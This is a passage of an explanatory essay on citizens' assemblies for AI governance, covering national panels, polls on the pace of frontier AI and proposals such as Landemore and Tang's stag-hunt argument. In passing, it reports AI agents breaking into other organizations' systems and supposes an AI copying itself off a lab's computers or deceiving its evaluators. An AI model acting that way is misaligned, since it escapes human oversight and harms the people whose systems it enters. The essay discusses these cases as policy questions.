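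Because this was a poll, Meta received percentages rather than a list of requests to accept or refuse. This makes it hard for outsiders to judge whether the company acted on the results.

In 2023, OpenAI gave ten teams $100,000 each to test ways for the public to help decide what rules AI systems should follow. The program, "Democratic Inputs to AI", was a set of experiments with methods including online discussion and voting, not a citizens' assembly. In early 2024, the company said it would form a team to work on using public input in its models.

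Also in 2023, Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project invited about 1,000 Americans to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on one another's suggestions online. Participants did not meet, hear experts or discuss the rules as a group. Anthropic turned the most widely supported rules into a "constitution", a set of written principles, and used it to train an experimental model. It later added one principle from the exercise, on respect for disabled people, to the constitution of its public model, Claude.

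Companies can act on such results much faster than governments because they don't need a parliament to agree. But the companies also chose to ask how their products should behave, and they had little to lose from the answers. Asking the public whether to delay the next model would have been a much harder test of their willingness to act on the results.

Many people would probably distrust a company's assembly on that question. In the Swiss survey, only 10 percent had high trust in technology companies such as Google and OpenAI to develop and use AI responsibly, and fewer than 2 percent had high trust in social media companies such as Meta. The Irish experiment found that an assembly can help with people who distrust politicians, but a company that convened one would have to persuade people who distrust the company itself.

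### What was on the agenda

The table shows how far the three main panels got with each subject.

| Subject | Belgium | Switzerland | Snohomish County |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs | Key message | One of five issues | Proposal fell just short |
| Public services | Health care and schools | Mainly education | Main subject |
| Personal data | Stronger European protection | Rules and audits | Legal recourse after leaks |
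| Data centers and the environment | Key message | Brief mention | Appendix |
| Loss of human control | People involved throughout | General statement, no specific proposal | People make final decisions |
| Pace of frontier AI | Wanted Europe to develop AI faster | Perhaps too fast for politics | Outside the question |

In Snohomish County, the narrow question explains most of the gaps. Some members wanted to discuss the effects of data centers on the environment, but facilitators kept steering them back to what the county controlled. A few members wrote environmental proposals in their own time, and the organizers eventually agreed to print them as an appendix. Hillary Moralez, who had arrived hoping to stop the use of AI altogether, said she had realized that this was "completely not an option". A county can refuse to buy an AI system but can't stop companies from developing one, so her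 change of mind is weak evidence of what she would have wanted from a body with that power.

The questions in Belgium and Switzerland were broad enough to include catastrophic risk, meaning harm on the scale of mass deaths or a permanent loss of human control. In the survey conducted before the Swiss assembly started, 63 percent of respondents were very or extremely concerned that AI might become too powerful or uncontrollable, more than were concerned about jobs.

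When people could choose up to two priorities for Swiss policy, protecting personal data received 36.4 percent of the answers and preventing uncontrolled or dangerous AI received 21.3 percent. The EPFL AI Center reports that 68 percent of people chose protecting personal data, which implies that about 40 percent chose preventing uncontrolled or dangerous AI.

None of the assembly's five issues was about this risk. In the introduction to their report, the members call AI a "good servant, bad master" and ask for limits on how far systems can make decisions on their own, but no proposal specifies the limits or who should enforce them. The members may have preferred problems that Switzerland could solve by itself. They also had only four days, and the experts may have spent more time on other subjects. Although members could choose their own issues, public concern about a severe risk was not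 enough to get it into the proposals.

Belgian members came closer to discussing severe risks. In a poem for the report, one member compared AI to TNT and the splitting of the atom. The panel wanted international agreements on AI, cited those on nuclear weapons and landmines as models, and thought a few willing countries could start without waiting for the rest. These agreements would cover ethics, the climate and social justice, but the panel did not propose limiting how powerful AI systems could become.

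They did consider AI in war and concluded that people must remain responsible for what machines do. They could accept a machine's decision if people had helped prepare it and had checked the data. Some uses even seemed desirable to them, because more accurate targeting might spare civilians.

The Swiss members thought AI was developing "perhaps too rapidly for the pace of politics", and the Belgian members thought the EU took too long to decide. Both panels wanted governments to move faster, and neither asked developers to slow down. The Belgian members worried that international agreements might hold back European companies and benefit other powers, which is a common argument against a slowdown. But the organizers never asked them to weigh this concern against the chance of a catastrophe, so they may not have had a considered view on whether to slow AI development.

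### How members' opinions changed

The Swiss members viewed AI more favorably at the end than at the beginning, according to an exit survey that 39 of the 40 completed. The change was statistically significant, but there was no comparison group, and four days with AI researchers may have had an effect that a different set of witnesses would not. *Deliberation and AI Optimism* (Arnesen, Tai and Serban) also cites earlier research in which deliberative polling increased optimism about AI.

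In Snohomish County, some members' views moved closer together. Moralez came to see how AI could help with translation. Dhruv Raithatha, a software engineer who had wanted to help the county make the most of AI, said he now gave more thought to its social effects and to fairness. These are individual accounts, and members who enjoyed the experience may have been more likely to talk to reporters.

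An assembly could make people more optimistic about AI in general without making them less willing to support strict limits on the most dangerous systems. The Swiss members asked for new laws and independent audits after their view of AI had improved. In the Swiss survey, 63 percent agreed that AI makes life simpler and 70 percent wanted the authorities to regulate its development strictly, so at least 33 percent held both opinions.

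## Proposals for an assembly on frontier AI

By the autumn of 2026, how fast companies should build more powerful AI systems had become an open political dispute, and several people proposed giving the question to an assembly. The panels held on AI so far did not have to decide it.

AI agents run by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had since broken into other organizations' computer systems, and people inside the industry had begun asking for a slowdown. In July, employees of frontier AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a letter with 1,386 signatures. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to control the pace of automated AI research. They wanted governments to have the option of gaining more time, and wrote that no company or country could easily slow down alone. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei,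 and, according to Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, OpenAI's chief scientist.

On September 12, Amodei called on developers to "pace the frontier" until safety work and independent oversight could catch up. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed the idea but did not help work out the details. President Trump rejected it, telling reporters that "whoever wins AI, wins."

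### What Americans think about the pace of AI

Four national polls in September and October 2026 asked Americans about the speed of AI development. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) gives their wording and results.

| Poll | Question | Too fast, or should slow down or stop | About right or too slow, or should continue or speed up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac, September 24–27 | What should companies do about powerful AI until its safety can be evaluated? | 77% | 19% |
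| Economist/YouGov, October 2–5 | Is AI advancing too quickly or too slowly? | 71% | 22% |
| AP-NORC, September 24–28 | Is AI developing too fast, not fast enough or about right? | 64% | 35% |
| CBS News/YouGov, September 16–18 | What should companies do about the speed of research and development? | 55% | 44% |

The Quinnipiac and CBS polls were about a week apart and both asked what companies should do, but their results differ by 22 points. Wording probably explains much of the gap, since Quinnipiac's options for stopping and slowing down included a reason, "until their safety can be evaluated", and CBS's did not. If a reason that short can move so many people, many of them don't have a settled opinion. Only 12 percent chose a halt in response to CBS's neutral question, and CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported that Americans want to slow development but not stop it.

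People can also think AI is moving too fast without wanting anyone to slow it down. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026), AP-NORC's own summary, reports that 54 percent of Republicans hold that view. In the CBS poll, only 41 percent of Republicans wanted companies to slow down or stop.

Even so, the public does not resist slower development. In a Fox News poll in January, before the summer's incidents, 59 percent of voters said the use of AI was moving too quickly. In this respect the United States in 2026 resembles Ireland before the abortion referendum, where most people with an opinion already wanted change and politicians held back. An assembly that recommended a slowdown would therefore mainly put pressure on the government and the companies. It would have fewer reluctant citizens to win over than the French climate convention had.

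Irish politicians wanted political cover, however, and Trump has shown no sign of wanting it. British ministers who did not want to restrict flying ignored their climate assembly on that subject, and voters may not punish a president who ignores an assembly on AI. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports a September poll of 1,502 registered voters in which AI came last on a list of 13 issues they cared about. The same voters thought that the public should decide the future of AI, not Silicon Valley billionaires. A group founded by Alex Bores, a politician who campaigns for AI safety, commissioned the poll and had no obvious reason to make AI look unimportant.

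Polls also provide little evidence of which downsides people would accept. None of the four questions mentioned delayed medical discoveries, more expensive services or a Chinese lead. When AP-NORC asked about priorities, about eight in ten adults rated keeping AI under human control as extremely or very important. Slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). But people rated each goal separately, so they never had to choose between them.

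Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, reports that 63 percent of respondents in a Wall Street Journal poll favored pausing AI development and data center construction so that the country could put safeguards in place. A pause would have a visible economic cost, but a person who only objected to a nearby data center could also have said yes.

Frazier (2026), introducing an interview in *Citizens' Assemblies in AI Governance*, writes that polls give only a broad indication of how the public may judge different proposals. An assembly could do better because members could hear about the possible downsides of a year's delay and then say whether they still wanted it. Support for slower AI could shrink once members consider those downsides, just as members of the French climate convention split over a lower motorway speed limit.

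An assembly may also be useful because many people distrust politicians on AI. In the AP-NORC poll, 39 percent of adults trusted neither party to do a good job on the issue. In the Irish survey experiment, an assembly affected only people who distrusted politicians.

### The race as a stag hunt

The most ambitious proposal came eleven days after Amodei's statement. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore and Tang, 2026) calls for a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of the labs and national governments. Audrey Tang was Taiwan's first minister of digital affairs.

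The proposals start from the fact that the heads of the labs can agree about slowing down and still not do it. Companies are racing each other, and the United States is racing China. American labs and officials resist binding rules by arguing that China would win, which makes the race with China the best excuse for the race between companies.

Landemore and Tang think both races are closer to a "stag hunt", named after a story by Rousseau, than to a prisoner's dilemma, which is how many people describe such races. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other side does. Rousseau's hunters can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts, but each could leave to catch a hare, which is a small but certain meal. They all prefer a share of the stag, and a hunter goes after the hare only when he stops believing that the others will stay. The stag stands for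 development slow enough to be made safe, and the hare for the lead that one lab or country gains by racing ahead.

Some invented numbers show how this works. The table gives the value to one side of each combination of choices.

| | Rival slows down | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| We slow down | 4 | 0 |
| We race | 3 | 2 |

We should slow down if we are sure the rival will, because 4 is more than 3, and race if we are sure it will race. If we are unsure, slowing down is the better bet only when the chance that the rival also slows down is above two-thirds. Below that, both sides will race even if both prefer a slowdown.

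More players make this harder, since a single defector lets the stag escape. Suppose each of five labs thinks that each of the others is 90 percent likely to hold back, independently of the rest. The chance that all four others hold back is then 0.9^4, or about 66 percent, which is just under the threshold, so all five race. If each lab's confidence in each of the others rose to 95 percent, the chance would be 81 percent and all five would slow down. A modest increase in trust can therefore change the outcome without coercion, which is why Landemore and Tang look for assurance rather than a world authority.

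The argument depends on racing alone being worth less (3 in the table) than a shared slowdown (4). If racing alone were worth 5, each side would race even if it were certain that its rival would not, and assurances would not help. Trump's remark about winning suggests that he sees the race this way. Landemore and Tang answer that a shared slowdown is worth more than a temporary lead that might ruin everyone, including the leader.

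Whether that is right depends on how likely catastrophe is. Suppose a lead is worth 5 if all goes well and nothing if it ends in catastrophe. Racing alone is then worth less than 4 only if the chance of catastrophe exceeds 20 percent. A lab chief who fears catastrophe and a president who does not could therefore be playing different games against the same rivals. Assurance about those rivals would change the lab chief's choice, but the president would need evidence about the danger to choose differently.

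### The assembly as a witness

According to Landemore and Tang, assurance requires verification and a witness all sides believe. Verification has begun, with Amodei and Altman both promising independent evaluators employee-level access to their systems. But the labs engage these evaluators and define the risk levels they judge against, so rival companies, and especially rival governments, have little reason to be reassured.

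People chosen by lottery from around the world have no shares in a lab and no government office, so they could be more credible than evaluators hired by a lab. However, they could not discover a hidden training run. They would know only what inspectors told them, so a suspicious government would still have to trust the inspectors.

An assembly seems better suited to addressing the other weakness that Landemore and Tang identify, which is that the labs now define how much risk is too much. That is largely a question of values. If an assembly set the limits and the inspectors reported to it, no lab would set its own limits or judge whether it had met them. Rival labs might also find it easier to agree on limits that none of them had written.

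### Landemore's three stages

The idea of a global assembly on AI predates the calls to slow down. Landemore, Sorota and Tang (2023) argued for lottery-chosen citizens three years before those calls, in *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern*. In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* (August 2026), Landemore still preferred a process of meetings in as many countries as possible, ending in a global assembly. But she feared there was no longer time for this, and proposed three stages that would run at different speeds.

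First, the companies with the most popular chatbots would use them to ask hundreds of millions of people what AI should do, what it should never do and who should govern it. AI models would turn the answers into a draft "constitution" within months, with separate results for each region. People would then discuss the draft online, with AI systems as facilitators. The last stage would be local and national assemblies, with referendums where possible, and a global assembly that could ratify, amend or replace the earlier texts. The United Nations would convene it, and public money would pay for the national stages.

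Some evidence suggests that the earlier stages are feasible. In 2025, Anthropic used an AI interviewer to question nearly 81,000 users in 159 countries within a week, and in 2022, Meta brought almost 6,500 people from 32 countries into small online discussions. But participants were asked about products and online harassment, and none of them had to give anything up.

The first stage would also reach only people who use chatbots, who probably like AI better than people who avoid it. Landemore accepts that this would limit the result's legitimacy, but replies that men wrote most early democratic constitutions without women, and later generations corrected the exclusion instead of discarding the constitutions. This example supports improving a flawed draft, but those exclusions lasted for generations, and she argues for starting with chatbots because there is very little time.

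She also cites an Economist investigation that compared 25 frontier models with surveys of people in 88 countries. The models often expressed more extreme values than the average respondent, and some were more secular or more individualist than any of the societies surveyed. Such models could skew a summary of the world's opinions toward their own. Landemore suggests having several models argue with one another so that reviewers could see which positions they dropped, though she notes that a few labs would still control all of them.

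### Smaller designs

Connected by Data, a British non-profit, held interviews and workshops in 2024 on how citizens could influence AI policy worldwide. This work produced five templates, which the Living Library lists. Connected by Data's *OpenGovHub discussion* (2024) describes how several of them would work.

| Template | What would happen |
|---|---|
| Review of AI summits and scientific reports | Citizens deliberate on what officials and scientists have produced |
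| Independent global assembly | Members write consensus reports meant to shape policy and public debate |
| Distributed dialogues | Partners hold local discussions on a common plan, and a global report combines them |
| Collective intelligence | Digital platforms gather opinions from many people for companies and governments |
| Commissioning body | Experts with a budget pay existing assemblies to consider AI |

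The commissioning body is perhaps the easiest of these proposals to start. For example, it could pay a permanent climate assembly to study the environmental effects of AI and supply the expert witnesses. The climate assembly would already have members, staff and some relationship with a government. But few existing assemblies have a remit that covers the speed of frontier research.

Reviewing official reports has become more practical for citizens since 2024, because the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance in August 2025, and the Dialogue is a regular meeting at which citizens could respond. The Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign to make community assemblies and global citizen deliberation part of such meetings, has about 30 supporting organizations, including the Ada Lovelace Institute and Missions Publiques, which organized Belgium's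 AI panel. Connected by Data is its interim secretariat. In July 2026 the campaign launched a white paper and sent the UN recommendations for the next Dialogue, and in September it held workshops to design a toolkit for local assemblies. A place at the Dialogue would let citizens address governments, but governments would not have to answer them.

Some proposals would give citizens a say in governing an AI company or in setting conditions for federal contracts. Landemore and the philosopher John Tasioulas suggested adding a worldwide citizens' assembly to OpenAI's board, or replacing the appointed directors with one, according to Democracy Without Borders. This would give members real power over one lab. In a stag hunt, however, a lab that binds itself alone is worse off if the others don't do the same. Tech Policy Press' *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* instead proposes an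 American council chosen by lottery. The council would pick a small set of constitutions for AI models, and a company would have to adopt one of them to win federal contracts.

### Which decisions to give to citizens

A blogger who writes as Xiyue considers whether four tasks suit an assembly in *What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide* (Xiyue, 2026), and gives citizens most of the work on three of them.

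Assembly members would decide which ends society values and how much risk it should bear for them. They would set limits on emergency powers in advance, so that officials could act fast within bounds the public had approved. They would later review whether institutions had acted legitimately. Specialists would diagnose technical incidents, because this takes speed and expertise and the details could be dangerous to share.

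Suppose an AI system copies itself onto computers outside a lab. Specialists would work out how it escaped and what it could do. Officials might want to disconnect a data center that also serves hospitals. An assembly could have decided a year earlier whether officials may do this, for how long, and whom they must tell. Afterwards, citizens could judge whether officials had stayed within those limits.

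This is a more convincing role for an assembly than setting the pace of AI in general, and it avoids asking members to settle disputes among engineers. But values and diagnosis are hard to separate in practice. If citizens set the limit "Stop training if the system can deceive its evaluators", specialists would still decide what counts as deception and how to test for it. A lab that wanted to continue would dispute the test rather than the limit. The later review would matter most in such cases, so citizens would need access to the specialists' reasoning as well as their conclusion.

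### Speed

Many assemblies have been slower than AI development. Belgium's panel met too late to affect the EU's AI law, and France's law on assisted dying took almost four years.

But a government can get an answer much faster if it needs to, as South Korea did on two reactors in about four months. That is too slow to help during an incident, but fast enough to set a rule before the next generation of models. Organizers could save more time by running stages in parallel. In a discussion published by Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs, Tang proposed gathering issues online while regional and global assemblies met.

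DemocracyNext's *AI governance* goes further and suggests that deliberation may usefully slow decisions down just enough to take safety into account. That works only if the companies wait for the assembly's verdict. A government could suspend the largest training runs while the assembly met, much as Korea halted work on its reactors. Without a suspension, the system under discussion could already be in use by the time members voted.

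### Secrets and disagreement among experts

Labs have good reasons to withhold some of what an assembly would want to know. A detailed account of how a model found a flaw in banking software could help criminals, and details of the model's training could help a competitor.

Members can judge many questions without such details. To decide how much risk to accept, for example, they need to know what a system did in tests, how sure the testers are and what could go wrong, but not how to reproduce what the system did. They would still depend on whoever summarized the restricted material for them. Oregon's panels suggest a partial remedy, because members there chose neutral witnesses to question. An AI assembly could choose several specialists from different institutions to see the material and answer members' questions. Members would then learn whether the specialists disagreed about the summary's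 fairness.

Disagreement among experts is a harder problem for an AI assembly than it was for climate assemblies, whose members could take the basic science as settled. AI specialists disagree about whether a catastrophe is likely. Even people who want a way to slow down AI development differ about the risks of trying. Shengjia Zhao, who signed the employees' letter, commented that a bad implementation could make things worse.

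Citizens could recommend conditional rules, such as requiring a lab to stop if its model evades human control in a test that both optimists and pessimists accept. An optimist should have little objection to that rule because she expects the model to pass, and a pessimist should find it valuable. The two might not agree on any test, but conditional rules give members a way to act on a disagreement they can't settle by voting on who is right. The Korean panel did something similar when it voted to finish the reactors and asked for stricter safety standards.

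### Who chooses the evidence, and who pays

Whoever picks the witnesses can push an assembly toward a result, and the labs know far more about frontier systems than anyone else. A panel that learns about AI mostly from people who build it may come to share their assumptions. Critics of Belgium's panel had the same worry about its product demonstrations.

Korea's solution, a briefing book with a chapter from each side, would be harder to copy for AI because the debate has more than two sides. Some critics want to stop frontier research, others think talk of extinction distracts from harm to workers and artists, and many researchers expect great benefits and manageable risks. A fair briefing would need chapters from all of them, and the organizers would have to decide which groups qualified for one. Publishing that choice early, with the objections to it, would be better than leaving it undisclosed.

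Funding raises the same suspicion. Landemore, who advised OpenAI's 2023 program on public input, asks Amodei, Altman and Mark Zuckerberg to pay for and run the first stages because, she argues, no government can reach a billion people in a week. She wants the UN to guarantee that the companies do not end up owning the process.

By then, however, the companies would have written the questions, run the models that summarized the answers and paid for the process. Few people in the Swiss survey had high trust in technology companies, so opponents could probably discredit the result by pointing to the companies' involvement alone.

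Funding from AI labs may be acceptable for a consultation on how chatbots should behave, but probably not for a decision on whether those labs may train their next models. Foundations could pay instead, as they did for most of Britain's climate assembly. A government could also pay for the assembly itself, or charge every large lab a compulsory fee and give none of them a say in how organizers spend it.

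### No authority over companies or rival states

One Project's *How to Make AI* calls for assemblies with the authority to set binding goals and constraints on AI. No global body could do this today. Landemore compares her proposed constitution to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court can enforce but governments and campaigners invoke. She thinks countries that refused to take part could lose diplomatic goodwill and access to joint safety research and favorable supplies of chips.

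The comparison with human rights doesn't fit well with the plan's case for urgency. She says the declaration gained its weight over decades, but she chose a fast process because the world may not have even a few years. It is also doubtful that the penalties would work. American companies design most of the advanced chips used for AI, so other countries can't threaten the United States by withholding them. Exclusion might influence a medium-sized country but would have little effect on the two governments that matter most.

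An assembly without authority could still influence the AI race if political parties or movements took up its findings. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* criticizes research on AI and democracy for concentrating on sortition and deliberation, and argues for paying more attention to enduring publics. Members who go home after three months can't keep asking a president why he ignored them, so an assembly on AI would need lasting allies, such as unions, churches and campaign groups, before it reported.

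### If members want to go faster

Supporters of an assembly on the pace of AI mostly expect it to favor caution, but the members might not. Belgium's panel wanted Europe to develop AI faster, and Swiss members grew more favorable to AI as they deliberated. In 2016, a citizens' jury in South Australia rejected a plan that the government sponsoring it had hoped to advance. AI companies would gladly cite a vote to speed up from a representative sample of the world's people who had studied the risks.

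Organizers could prevent this by asking only how to slow down, but opponents of a slowdown could then dismiss the answer, as a Dutch member of parliament dismissed the climate assembly's advice. Landemore and Tang's title is about letting the people set the pace, and they would have little say over it if they could not answer "faster."

A vote by one country's assembly for fast development would not settle the matter, because people elsewhere would share the danger without having had a say. This is the best argument for a global assembly, since an out-of-control system would not stop at a border. Members who favored speed might also attach conditions, as members of Ireland's assembly did when they backed a carbon tax. Allowing fast development only with outside inspection would still be stricter than the rules labs face now.

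### What a national assembly could do

A global assembly that matched the world's population would have about 18 Indians, 17 Chinese and four Americans among every 100 members. This would represent humanity fairly, but a US senator could easily dismiss it. It would also have no parliament to report to and no voters who could remove a government for ignoring it.

Congress could promise in advance to debate a national assembly's recommendations and send them to a bipartisan committee, as Ireland's parliament did on abortion and the carbon tax. It could then turn them into law for companies on US territory, for instance by requiring a license for the largest training runs or giving inspectors a right of entry. Even without a new law on AI development, a government could use its own purchases to influence developers, as in the proposal for a council on AI constitutions. The government could also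 bind assembly members to secrecy and let some of them see restricted evidence, which would be much harder in an assembly with members from rival states.

Smaller countries would get less from an assembly on frontier AI. An Irish assembly could influence which AI systems people use in Ireland and how Irish ministers vote in the EU, but it could not directly change how fast a lab in California works.

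An American assembly would still face the argument that slowing down would let China win. It could respond by recommending a slowdown only if inspectors confirm that Chinese labs are slowing down too. Beijing might doubt an American promise to slow down, because the next president could drop it, just as a new South Korean president dropped the phase-out of nuclear power. Support from both parties and from a panel of ordinary Americans would make the promise somewhat more believable. A Chinese assembly would do less to reassure Washington, since American officials would doubt that its members had spoken freely. The officials would want inspectors in Chinese data centers instead, which China could allow without holding an assembly.
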